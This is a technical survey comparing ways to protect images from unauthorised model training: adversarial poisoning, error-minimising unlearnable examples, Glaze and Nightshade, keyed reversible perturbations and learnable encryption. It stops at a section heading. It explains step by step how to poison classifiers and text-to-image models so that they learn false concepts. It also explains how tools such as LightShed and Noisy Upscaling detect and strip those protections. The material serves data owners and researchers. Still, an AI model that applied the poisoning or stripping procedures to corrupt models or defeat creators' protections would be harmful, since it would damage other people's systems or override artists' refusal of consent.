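# Protecting training data from unauthorised model training: poisoning, unlearnable examples and encryption compared

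## The problem, the parties and the measures of success

Training-data protection means altering or encrypting images or text before release so that a machine-learning model trained on them without the owner's permission performs badly. Some methods spoil the data for anyone who lacks the original, while others let anyone with a secret key still train a good model. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, though similar work exists for text and program code.

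Much of the demand for protection comes from web scraping. Creators and publishers have sued AI developers for training on their pictures, in cases such as Andersen v. Stability AI and Getty Images v. Stability AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and to honour machine-readable copyright reservations. But courts and regulators act after the copying. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective alterations to images, argues that an owner's chance to intervene technically comes before the picture enters somebody else's system.

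A hypothetical picture agency publishes photographs of birds, each labelled with its species. A laboratory has paid for a licence to train a species classifier on them, and the agency wants that classifier to work. A scraper copies the same files from the agency's website and trains its own classifier without paying. The agency wants the scraper's classifier to fail, and wants visitors to the website to notice nothing odd about the pictures. *Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) starts from nearly the same situation, in which photographers and artists share their work online but want only paying customers to have the originals.

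The agency is the *owner*. The laboratory is an *authorised user*, someone the owner permits to train on the data, usually by handing over a key or the clean files. The scraper is an *unauthorised trainer*, as is a thief who copied the files from a private disk. The *protected data* are the altered or encrypted files that outsiders can obtain.

### How a model learns from labelled photographs

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class. In supervised training, every picture comes with the correct label, and a *loss* measures how badly the model did on that picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the model gives "heron" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a heron, the loss is about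 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For a batch of pictures, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

It repeats this over the whole collection, often about a hundred times. The trainer then measures accuracy on a *test set*, which contains pictures of the same classes but none of those used in training. A model that has only memorised its training pictures scores well on them and poorly on the test set.

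A model trained by gradient descent will learn any pattern that lowers the training loss, including one that the owner planted and that no test picture contains, so it may not learn what a heron looks like. Protection methods that leave the pictures viewable depend on this weakness. The owner adds a *perturbation*, which is a small change to the pixel values, to each picture. The owner usually limits it to ε = 8/255, so each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. People generally don't notice a change this small.

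Written out, the owner's problem has one optimisation nested inside another:

choose perturbations δ, each no larger than ε, to maximise the model's expected loss on clean test pictures,

where the model's weights are those that minimise the loss on the perturbed training pictures.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* that directly optimising the perturbations is intractable for deep networks. Each candidate set of perturbations would in principle need its own complete training run. Owners therefore approximate, commonly by training a *surrogate model* that stands in for the unauthorised trainer's unknown model and computing the perturbations against it.

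Most of the test results come from three image collections. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test pictures. Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

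ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes in its most commonly used version, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Although it is used here to test protections against unauthorised training, the organisers of the 2012 challenge collected its validation and test photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people then labelled them by hand (ImageNet, 2012).

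Perturbing a million full-sized pictures takes a lot of computation, so researchers mostly use subsets of ImageNet. These subsets differ, so two results on "an ImageNet subset" may not be comparable. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used the first 100 classes, but kept only a fifth of those images when they computed a separate perturbation for each picture. Their clean baseline accuracy with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, was 60.42% in the experiments with separate perturbations and 76.52% in those with one shared perturbation per class.

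Training can also start from a model already trained on a large general collection, instead of from random weights. In this approach, called *fine-tuning*, the trainer replaces the model's last layer to suit the new classes and continues gradient descent on the new data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) treats fine-tuning as the realistic case, and fine-tuning changes the results a good deal. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-10 pictures carrying error-minimising perturbations, patterns computed to make the training loss very small, and the model reached 19.93% on clean test pictures. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and got 61.82% against error-minimising perturbations. Against another protection method they got 82.72%, compared with 84.10% when the training data was clean.

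That clean figure is about ten points below the 94.77% that ResNet-18 reached when trained from random weights in the 2021 experiments. The training recipes differ, and accuracy after training on protected data is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy from the same recipe.

### What the owner controls and what the trainer controls

Owners lose control of their data once they release it. Huang and colleagues assume an owner who can alter only their own share of the data and cannot interfere with training or revise the files after release, such as a person uploading holiday photographs. Peng and Chen assume a stronger owner, who holds a complete, fully labelled dataset and can alter all of it. The bird agency resembles Peng and Chen's owner as long as its pictures are the only good source of labelled bird images, but it is much closer to Huang and colleagues' owner once scrapers can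 find plenty of others.

After release, the unauthorised trainer decides how the data is used. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 187 works, assumes in its threat model that the trainer has full control of the model's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The trainer may also use data augmentation, which means training the model on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture. Such copies can disturb a delicate perturbation even when the trainer does not know it is there.

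A trainer who knows the files are protected can also filter them, by compressing or denoising the pictures or by discarding suspicious ones. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers program code, assumes that the trainer knows which protection method the owner used and can build detectors for it. It places only three limits on the trainer, who has no access to the clean version reserved for authorised users, cannot inspect web-scale data by hand, and must avoid discarding too much unprotected code by mistake.

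A trainer who has unprotected pictures from elsewhere can add them directly to the training set or use them to undo the protection on other pictures. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used such unprotected data to turn protected pictures back into learnable ones.

The trainer also picks the task. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) considers a trainer who collects protected pictures and relabels them with a different number of classes. The agency may have computed its perturbations for bird species, while the scraper may want to sort the same photographs by habitat. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, expect protection to hold across several tasks because the owner cannot know which one the trainer will choose.

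The owner is therefore at a disadvantage that no single method removes. The owner has one chance to protect the data before release and can test it on only a finite number of models, while the trainer may use a model that did not exist at the time. A reported failure to train is evidence about the models and countermeasures that researchers tried, and may not hold for later ones.

Keys introduce another party, whom Wang and colleagues describe as an attacker who steals or buys the key, removes the perturbations and republishes the clean pictures. A paying customer can also leak the data. In one scenario from *From Compression to Accountability* (2026), an authorised user passes it to someone who trains an infringing model. Perturbations don't help once a clean copy is circulating. Any method that gives clean data to licensees, with or without a key, relies on their honesty and on the security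 of their computers.

### Hiding, spoiling and proving

Owners may want to keep people from seeing the pictures, to keep models from learning from them, or to prove afterwards that someone trained on them. A method that serves one of these aims may not help with another, or may even work against it.

*Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) describes a user who wants to hide images from an untrusted cloud server rented to train a classifier. The user encrypts both the training and the test images before sending them, so the server's operator has no key and sees no recognisable content. The encrypted images must still be learnable, because the server has to produce an accurate model from them. The bird agency, by contrast, wants a scraper's copy of its images to be unlearnable, and its perturbed herons remain recognisable to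 anyone who looks at them.

Proving misuse usually depends on what the unauthorised model has learned. The owner can embed a watermark in the training data and later check whether a suspect model shows the associated behaviour. Other auditing methods look for traces of a dataset in a model's internals. *idSCD* (2026), which presents one such method, cautions that the results are statistical evidence rather than definitive proof of use, especially in legal settings.

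An owner who wants both to spoil training and to have a watermark as proof cannot simply combine the two techniques. When Wang and colleagues added training-blocking perturbations to watermarked pictures, the extractor's share of misread watermark bits rose from 0.39% to 7.51% in one test. They had to train a second extractor for pictures that carry both.

The methods compared here aim to stop useful training, and the encryption methods also hide the data's content. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable data from three related techniques. Machine unlearning removes the influence of data from a model after training, and adversarial attacks alter the inputs of a finished model to mislead it. Backdoor attacks plant a hidden trigger in the training data but leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so a scraper could still use the resulting model.

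### Sorting the methods by two questions

Two practical questions distinguish the methods better than their names do: whether people can still view the protected data, and what a key holder does with the key.

| Method | Can people view the protected data? | What the authorised user does |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning and unlearnable examples | Yes | Gets a clean copy separately, since there is no key |
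| Reversible perturbations | Yes | Removes the change with the key, then trains normally |
| Data tied to an authorised model | Yes | Trains through the change, without removing it |
| Learnable encryption | No | Trains on scrambled images and encrypts test inputs with the same key |
| Ordinary file encryption | No | Decrypts the files, then trains normally |

In the first row, authorisation happens outside the data. Xiao and colleagues would give authorised users the clean code through licensing or access control, which they regard as a complement to the technical defence. If the perturbation is reversible, the owner does not have to distribute a second dataset. In Peng and Chen's scheme, the key is the set of parameters for one invertible transformation per class. The laboratory downloads the same public files as the scraper and uses the key to undo the change. It then trains an ordinary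 model on the restored data, and that model works on any new photograph.

A more unusual arrangement lets the authorised user train directly on the altered pictures. *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) describes pictures whose perturbations the owner computes for one authorised network. That network can learn from them, while other networks should not be able to. The authorised user never needs the clean files and so has less to leak, but must use the network that the owner chose.

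With learnable encryption, the key is needed for as long as the model is in use. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), the key determines how to shuffle the pixel values inside each small block of a picture. The trainer shuffles every training picture this way, and anyone who later wants a prediction must shuffle the test picture with the same key. A laboratory that built a bird-identification app this way would need the key, or a service that applies it, for every query. The advantage, as *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) explains, is that the encrypted pictures can be used directly for training and testing, and they generally show no visual information about the originals.

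### Measuring protection

Four accuracies are enough to judge a method if all four are measured on the same clean test pictures. A keyed model may be given encrypted versions of those pictures.

*Clean accuracy* is the accuracy a model reaches after training on unaltered data. *Authorised accuracy* is what a key holder's model reaches. *Unauthorised accuracy* is the highest that an unauthorised trainer achieves, including with countermeasures. *Outsider accuracy* is what someone achieves with the unauthorised trainer's other resources, such as pretrained weights or pictures from elsewhere, but without ever having had the owner's data in any form.

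The third definition uses the best accuracy an unauthorised trainer can get, which may be much higher than the accuracy from ordinary training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report 28.12% accuracy for ordinary training on a fully protected CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss and so makes the model less sensitive to small patterns, reached 74.5% on their protected data, so 74.5% is the figure to use. Published unauthorised accuracies cover only the methods people have tried, so they are lower limits on what a determined trainer could get.

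Suppose the agency's photographs cover ten bird species. In this invented example, clean accuracy is 94%, the licensed laboratory reaches 92%, the scraper's best attempt reaches 60%, and an outsider who has none of the agency's photographs but has other bird pictures reaches 55%.

| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the authorised user | 94 − 92 | 2 points |
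| Gap between authorised user and unauthorised trainer | 92 − 60 | 32 points |
| Outsider's gain from the protected data | 60 − 55 | 5 points |

Protection can be measured by how much of the scraper's gain from the agency's photographs it prevents. The scraper's model could have reached 55% accuracy without those photographs. Adding the protected versions raised it to 60%, whereas clean ones would have raised it to about 94%, so the protection prevented about 34 of a possible 39 points of gain. Papers often stress instead how close the unauthorised model comes to guessing. The agency does badly by that standard, because chance is 10% and the scraper's model is 50 points above it, but 45 of those points did not depend on the agency's photographs.

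Measuring distance from chance can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a second hypothetical scraper has no other pictures and starts at 10%, and its model reaches 30% with the protected files. That is much closer to chance than 60%, but the scraper still gained 20 points from data it had no right to use. The owner wants to know whether taking the data was worth the trouble, and only the comparison with an outsider shows this. Xiao and colleagues include that comparison in their definition of success, which requires that unauthorised fine-tuning yield no meaningful gain over the base model.

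Huang and colleagues made measurements of this kind on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean images and images that each had a separate perturbation. When every image was protected, accuracy was 19.93%, which suggests near-total protection. Training on a clean fifth of the set alone gave 84.30%, and adding the protected four-fifths raised this to 86.85%. That is a gain of 2.55 points, whereas clean versions of the same images would have added more than 10. Adding protected images improved accuracy at every proportion tested, so the perturbations withheld most of the images' value but not all of it, which the 19.93% figure alone does not show.

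The gain can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a clean half of CIFAR-10 and got 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with perturbations from an earlier method raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with their own perturbations lowered accuracy to 69.68%. That deters a scraper who mixes everything together, but one who can tell which files are protected may delete them and return to 91.16%. Unauthorised accuracy means the best result with countermeasures, so the 21-point drop counts only while the protected files are hard to identify.

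Averages over all classes can mislead when the owner cares about only a few of them. In a face-recognition test, Huang and colleagues protected the pictures of 50 people in a training set that also held 10,525 unprotected people. The resulting model recognised the 50 in 16% of their clean test pictures and everyone else in 86%. Overall accuracy would hardly reflect this difference because the 50 are such a small share of the people. An outsider with no pictures of those 50 would score zero on them, because the outsider's classifier would have no labels for them. The protected photographs therefore still raised the trainer's accuracy on those people by up to 16 points.

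## Adversarial poisoning: perturbations that teach wrong associations

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Changing each pixel value in a photograph of a heron by at most 8/255, the usual limit, can make a classifier that recognised the original label it a gull, even though the photograph looks the same. For years researchers studied such inputs as a security problem for finished models. In adversarial poisoning, the data owner alters training pictures in the same way so that a model trained on them learns false associations between pictures and labels.

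Computing an adversarial example resembles training with the weights and the pixels exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the computer adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, repeats two updates to the perturbation δ:

δ ← δ + (step size × sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

δ ← δ, with every value outside the range −ε to ε cut back to the nearer limit

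To push the heron towards a particular wrong class, the owner calculates the loss as though "gull" were the correct label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The owner has no access to the scraper's model, so poisoning relies on *transfer*, meaning that a perturbation computed against one network often misleads another trained independently. In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint image statistics that networks use and people ignore. They add that a decade of new architectures has not removed this weakness.

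### Replacing the nested problem with a simpler one

The owner wants perturbations that give the trained model a high loss on clean pictures. Solving this nested problem directly requires calculating how a tiny change to one training pixel would affect the finished model. The change affects every weight update in the training run, and a hundred passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 39,000 updates. The computer would have to trace the effect back through all of them to improve the perturbations once. Exact solutions exist for some simple models, such as support vector machines, but not for deep networks.

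Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, avoided the inner training run altogether. They trained one surrogate on clean data, froze it, and computed ordinary adversarial examples against it. For the bird agency, the procedure would go like this:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean photographs until it recognises the species well.
2. Assign every species a wrong one, such as gull for heron, so that no species keeps its own name and no two share a target.
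3. Perturb each heron photograph, within ε = 8/255, until the surrogate classifies it as a gull. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps per picture.
4. Publish the perturbed photograph under its true label, "heron".

They also tried an untargeted version, which raises the surrogate's loss on the true label without specifying a wrong class. In both versions the owner can perturb each picture independently, so the agency could protect new photographs as they arrive.

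The results below are for ResNet-18 networks that Fowl and colleagues trained from random weights on data in which every image was perturbed, then tested on clean images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Chosen wrong class, ε = 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
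| Chosen wrong class, ε = 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 0.1% |

Random noise of the same maximum size left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage depends on the direction of the pixel changes. The perturbations also transferred from the ResNet-18 surrogate to four other architectures, which reached between about 6% and 11% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 data with untargeted perturbations of up to 8/255.

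The choice of wrong class matters far more on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push ImageNet's thousand classes towards a relatively small number of wrong ones. A pattern that appears under many labels doesn't help a network tell those labels apart, so the network doesn't learn to use it. If every class has its own target, each pattern predicts one label.

### Why a model can do worse than guessing

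To score consistently below random guessing, a model must have learned something about the classes and be applying it wrongly.

Suppose the scraper trains a network on the agency's perturbed heron photographs. They contain faint features that networks associate with gulls, but they are all labelled "heron", so the network learns to associate those features with herons. It then misclassifies clean photographs of gulls as herons. It also misclassifies clean photographs of herons, because the training data included photographs of another species that contained heron features but were labelled as that species.

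Several experiments by Fowl and colleagues support this account. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training pictures but only 6.16% of the clean originals. When the perturbations targeted chosen wrong classes, the new network also confused the same pairs of classes as the surrogate. For example, if the owner had perturbed dog pictures towards "cat", the new network classified clean cat pictures as dogs.

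The most direct test changed only the labels. Fowl and colleagues kept the untargeted perturbed pictures but labelled each one with the class the surrogate assigned to it. Accuracy on clean test pictures rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when they used the surrogate's full list of probabilities as the label. Training on perturbed pictures of dogs labelled "cat" evidently helped the network a good deal in recognising real cats.

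Some of this knowledge might have come from the surrogate's labels, regardless of the pictures. To check, Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate label SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained a network on the result. It reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10, well above chance, so the labels account for part of the recovery but not most of it. They also relabelled the data with chosen wrong classes and removed every photograph of a cat. The resulting network still recognised cats in unperturbed photographs, even though cat features had appeared in its training data only as perturbations on pictures of other things.

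Fowl and colleagues argue that a trainer cannot use relabelling as a countermeasure, because it requires the surrogate model, which cannot be trained without the clean data. That holds for untargeted perturbations, but a fixed swap of classes looks easier to undo. A trainer with a few clean, labelled pictures could see that the model assigns most cats to one particular wrong class, and could map its predictions back to the correct classes. Accuracy below chance therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the data, and an owner who pairs the classes this way should at least keep the pairing secret.

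### How much of the data's value the perturbations withhold

Some trainers also have clean pictures. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone gave 82.30% accuracy, and adding the perturbed nine-tenths raised this to 85.34%. Clean versions of those nine-tenths would have raised it to about 94.56%, so the perturbations prevented roughly three-quarters of the possible gain. When half the set was clean, adding the perturbed half slightly lowered accuracy, from 92.48% to 92.20%. Fowl and colleagues also repeated the face-recognition test of Huang and colleagues. The model recognised the 50 protected people in 8% of their clean pictures, half the rate with error-minimising perturbations.

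All of these figures assume ordinary training. When Fowl and colleagues used adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed towards chosen wrong classes, the network reached 83.01% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 7.25% in the table. An unauthorised trainer can therefore reach at least 83%. Other countermeasures were much less effective. Blurring the pictures gave 11.94%, and clipping the gradients and adding noise to them during training gave 24.61%.

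The success of adversarial training fits the explanation above, since it teaches a network to ignore small patterns like the planted features. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as the surrogate, the resulting perturbations hardly worked, leaving ResNet-18 at 81.79% accuracy. Presumably such a network relies on coarser features that a change of 8/255 cannot imitate.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, however, because it requires new perturbations for every batch. It also lowers accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for ResNet-50, a deeper network, on clean ImageNet. These drawbacks would be significant for a scraper with a large, varied collection, but they are much smaller on CIFAR-10.

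### Gradient alignment and neural tangent attacks

Two other methods from 2021 stay closer to the original nested problem. A few months before the wrong-class method, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, tried to perturb pictures so that the gradients they produce in ordinary training move the weights in a direction that makes the model worse on clean pictures.

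To define "worse", they used a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss falls as p falls. The owner then chooses perturbations to minimise

1 − cos(gradient of the reversed loss on clean pictures, gradient of the ordinary loss on perturbed pictures)

The expression is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The owner computes both gradients at the weights of one trained model, but a new model will pass through many other weights during training, where the two may be less well aligned.

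The method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.16% to 36.83% when the test used the owner's own architecture and training recipe. With an independent recipe, accuracy fell to 55.34%. On ImageNet, the method lowered accuracy from 65.70% to 37.58%. The later wrong-class method, though a cruder approximation, lowered ImageNet accuracy to 1.57% with the same amount of training.

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the training run with a formula. Theorists had shown that when a network is extremely wide, its average prediction after t steps of gradient descent depends only on similarity scores between pictures, known as the neural tangent kernel. For a set of held-out pictures, the prediction is

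K_vt K_tt⁻¹ (I − e^(−η K_tt t)) Y

Here K_tt holds the similarities among the perturbed training pictures, K_vt holds the similarities between the held-out and training pictures, I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and Y holds the training labels. The owner can use this formula to calculate the loss on clean held-out pictures and differentiate that loss with respect to the training pixels, without backpropagating through a training run. This addresses both levels of the problem, but for an idealised network that nobody will train in practice.

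The formula also lets the owner optimise many perturbations together. Inverting the similarity matrix takes a lot of computation, so Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 pictures, and the optimisation took about five hours in all. In one set of tests, ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy when they optimised each picture alone, but only 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. The number of training steps t also matters, because trainers usually stop early and a perturbation tuned for a long run may never take effect.

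In its best setting, the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%. The ImageNet test covered only two classes, bulbul and jellyfish, and accuracy fell from 99.80% to 76.40%, where guessing would give 50%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that several newer methods protect data better than NTGA, and that adversarial training and image transformations weaken its protection.

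### Glaze: moving an artist's style

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures and has no fixed list of classes. In a common design, a *feature extractor* compresses each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the picture shows and how it looks. A generator learns to predict these features from the caption, and a decoder turns the predicted features back into a picture.

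The owner can poison a picture by perturbing it until its features nearly match those of a very different picture, a technique known as *feature collision*. People still see the original picture with a fitting caption, but the generator learns to connect that caption with the other picture's features.

Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, uses this idea against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a public image generator on as few as 20 works by one artist and then produces new pictures in that artist's manner. As Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, explain, the program first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own. An existing model then redraws the artwork in that style, say as a Van Gogh oil painting, with the subject and composition kept. Finally, Glaze searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

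‖features of the redrawn picture − features of (original + δ)‖² + α × max(visible change − p, 0)

The second term penalises perturbations whose visible change exceeds a budget p, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Instead of setting a fixed limit per pixel, Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, which approximates how different two pictures look to people. The redrawn picture has the same content as the original, so the perturbation mostly changes the style. An earlier tool that shifted all features at once performed poorly on image generators.

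Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge Glaze's protection because no test set can determine whether a picture imitates someone's style. With a perturbation budget of p = 0.05, the protection was successful in 93.3% of ratings, compared with 4.6% when the mimic had trained on unprotected art. The figure was still 87.2% when the artist had protected only a quarter of the works in the mimic's collection. These percentages are not comparable with classifier accuracy, partly because the raters also counted an ugly or incoherent imitation as a success for Glaze.

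### Nightshade: corrupting a concept for everyone

Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, is more aggressive. It is designed to corrupt the base model, so that everyone who uses it gets wrong pictures for a given word. Glaze is meant to spoil one person's fine-tuning on one artist, and its design assumes that most of that small training set is protected. Nightshade's poisoned images must overcome a much larger number of clean ones.

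Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that poisoning is feasible because even very large datasets contain few examples of most concepts. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the nouns they counted each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about "dog" has to outweigh only the pictures related to dogs.

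To make a model associate the word "dog" with cats, Nightshade selects real dog photographs whose captions are strongly about dogs. It then uses an image generator to produce several very typical cats from the prompt "a photo of a cat", and perturbs each dog photograph until its features resemble those of one of these cats. Because the captions and target features are so consistent, the poisoned pictures reinforce one another in training, whereas ordinary web pictures vary widely and their effects partly cancel out.

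With 50 poisoned images, 70–80% of the pictures the models produced for the poisoned word no longer showed the right concept. Shan and colleagues typically needed about 100 images for an attack they considered successful, and 200 raised the rate above 84%. Pairing cat pictures with dog captions took 500 to 1,000 images, and perturbations made with Glaze's method took about 800. The damage also spread to related words. In one test with 100 poisoned images, the success rate was 85% for the target concept and 76% for its closest neighbours, but only 5% for distant ones.

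The figure of 100 poisoned images comes from training sets far smaller than those of commercial generators. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three existing models with 100,000 new images each. In the from-scratch tests, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept, so the number needed grew in proportion to the clean data. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic, or some 620,000 images, relates to "dragon". At 2%, poisoning that concept would take over 12,000 images, which a large group of artists could produce. The figure of 100 is more applicable when a company updates an existing model with a modest batch of new images.

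### Detecting and removing the perturbations

Both tools held up well in their makers' own tests. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade against several general filters, including one that discarded images with unusually high loss and another that discarded images that seemed to match their captions poorly. Each of these two filters caught only 47% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. They noted that a filter built specifically for Nightshade might do better and left that to future work.

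Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues built one in *LightShed* (2025). The protection tools are public, so an attacker can run them on any pictures to get matching clean and protected versions. LightShed uses such pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that here estimates the perturbation in a picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a later study of these protections, describes the remaining steps. The program measures the entropy of the estimated perturbation, roughly how much information it contains, and flags the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimate from the picture. This works because the perturbations have a regular structure that a network can learn from examples.

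The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. The method also works on Glaze. New versions of either tool would give an attacker new pairs to train on, and pictures artists have already posted keep their old perturbations.

An attacker may not need the pairs. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses FLUX, a general-purpose image model, to clean protected pictures. FLUX outperformed INSIGHT, an earlier specialised attack, on accuracy and image quality. The paper also describes Noisy Upscaling, which adds random noise to a protected picture and then rebuilds it with an image upscaler. The Glaze tests had included noise, denoising and upscaling, and artists still rated the protection successful in more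 than 85% of cases. But the mimic in those tests trained on noisy or compressed pictures and repaired the generated imitations afterwards, whereas Noisy Upscaling repairs the pictures before training.

Shan and colleagues had anticipated some of this. When they released Glaze in March 2023, they told artists that it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it. They presented it as help for artists until law and regulation caught up. They defended Nightshade by arguing that any filter would have to process millions or billions of pictures, and that a trainer who detects and discards the poisoned ones has done what the artist wanted. If trainers can detect the poison but not remove it, Nightshade still works as an enforced "do not train" label.

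That reply is much weaker if trainers can remove the poison, because they then have no reason to discard the picture. The computation needed may still deter some scrapers, but cleaning a picture with one pass through an autoencoder probably takes far less than the 94 seconds on a graphics card that Nightshade needed, on average, to poison one.

### Authorised users need a clean copy

With all these methods, each perturbation results from a long optimisation on one particular picture, and no short secret key can reverse it. The bird agency would therefore have to keep two versions of its collection and send the clean one to the laboratory through a channel that the scraper cannot reach. The laboratory would lose no accuracy, since it would train on the originals.

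An owner can add a key to such a scheme so that authorised users can remove the poison. In a scenario from *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a company publishes poisoned video frames for self-driving car research. A laboratory that registers and accepts the terms receives a secret key, such as a 128-bit number, and can then run the company's algorithm, which cancels the poisoning noise in each frame by adding its inverse.

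## Unlearnable examples: perturbations that act as shortcuts

To make an unlearnable example, the owner perturbs a picture so that a surrogate model can classify it correctly very easily, whereas adversarial poisoning perturbs it so that the surrogate gets it wrong. The perturbation is such an easy predictor of the label that a model can reach a very low training loss without learning much about what the picture shows. Such a pattern is called a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is absent or uninformative in test data.

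Shortcuts also occur by accident. If the cows in a training set usually stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on cows photographed elsewhere. A planted shortcut can be just as simple. In *ConfounderGAN*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022) pasted a different square patch for each class into the corner of pictures from 25 ImageNet classes, and accuracy on clean test pictures fell from 70.9% to 35.4%. Anyone can see those patches. The methods below try to get a stronger effect from changes that people don't notice.

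### Error-minimising perturbations

Huang and colleagues introduced unlearnable examples in 2021, using perturbations that minimise the training loss. Their objective has two levels, and both lower the same loss:

minimise over the weights: the average over all pictures of [ the minimum over δ, within ±ε, of the loss on (picture + δ) with its true label ]

This "min-min" problem is easier to solve than the owner's original one because it leaves out accuracy on clean test images. The owner counts on that accuracy falling as a side effect.

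The side effect comes from how gradient descent uses the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. An untrained model with ten classes gives p ≈ 0.1, so the gradient has size of about 0.9. If a perturbation raises p to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to 0.01 and the image hardly changes the weights.

To protect CIFAR-10 with a separate perturbation for each picture, Huang and colleagues alternated between the surrogate's weights and the pixels:

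1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate.
2. Train it on the perturbed pictures for 10 batches.
3. Hold its weights fixed and adjust every picture's perturbation as for an adversarial example, but lowering the loss instead of raising it. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of size ε/10, with ε = 8/255.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed training pictures. Stop if it is below 1%. Otherwise return to step 2.

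Step 2 has to be short because a surrogate that has already learned to recognise the classes gives clean pictures a low loss, which leaves the owner little to minimise. Tian and colleagues had the same problem with a pretrained classifier, for which the best perturbation would have been none.

This *sample-wise* form gives each picture its own perturbation. In the *class-wise* form, all pictures of a class share one perturbation, which the owner builds up by taking a single step on each picture in turn. Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the training pictures to compute the class-wise perturbations and stopped once the error fell below 10%. This took about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for the sample-wise form.

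The bird agency could add its finished heron pattern to every new heron photograph immediately. But a shared pattern is easy to expose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that anyone with a single leaked original can subtract it from the published version to reveal the pattern on every other picture of that class. Without a leak, a scraper could average all the pictures in a class, which would blur the birds together but preserve the pattern.

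### Results on CIFAR-10 and on faces

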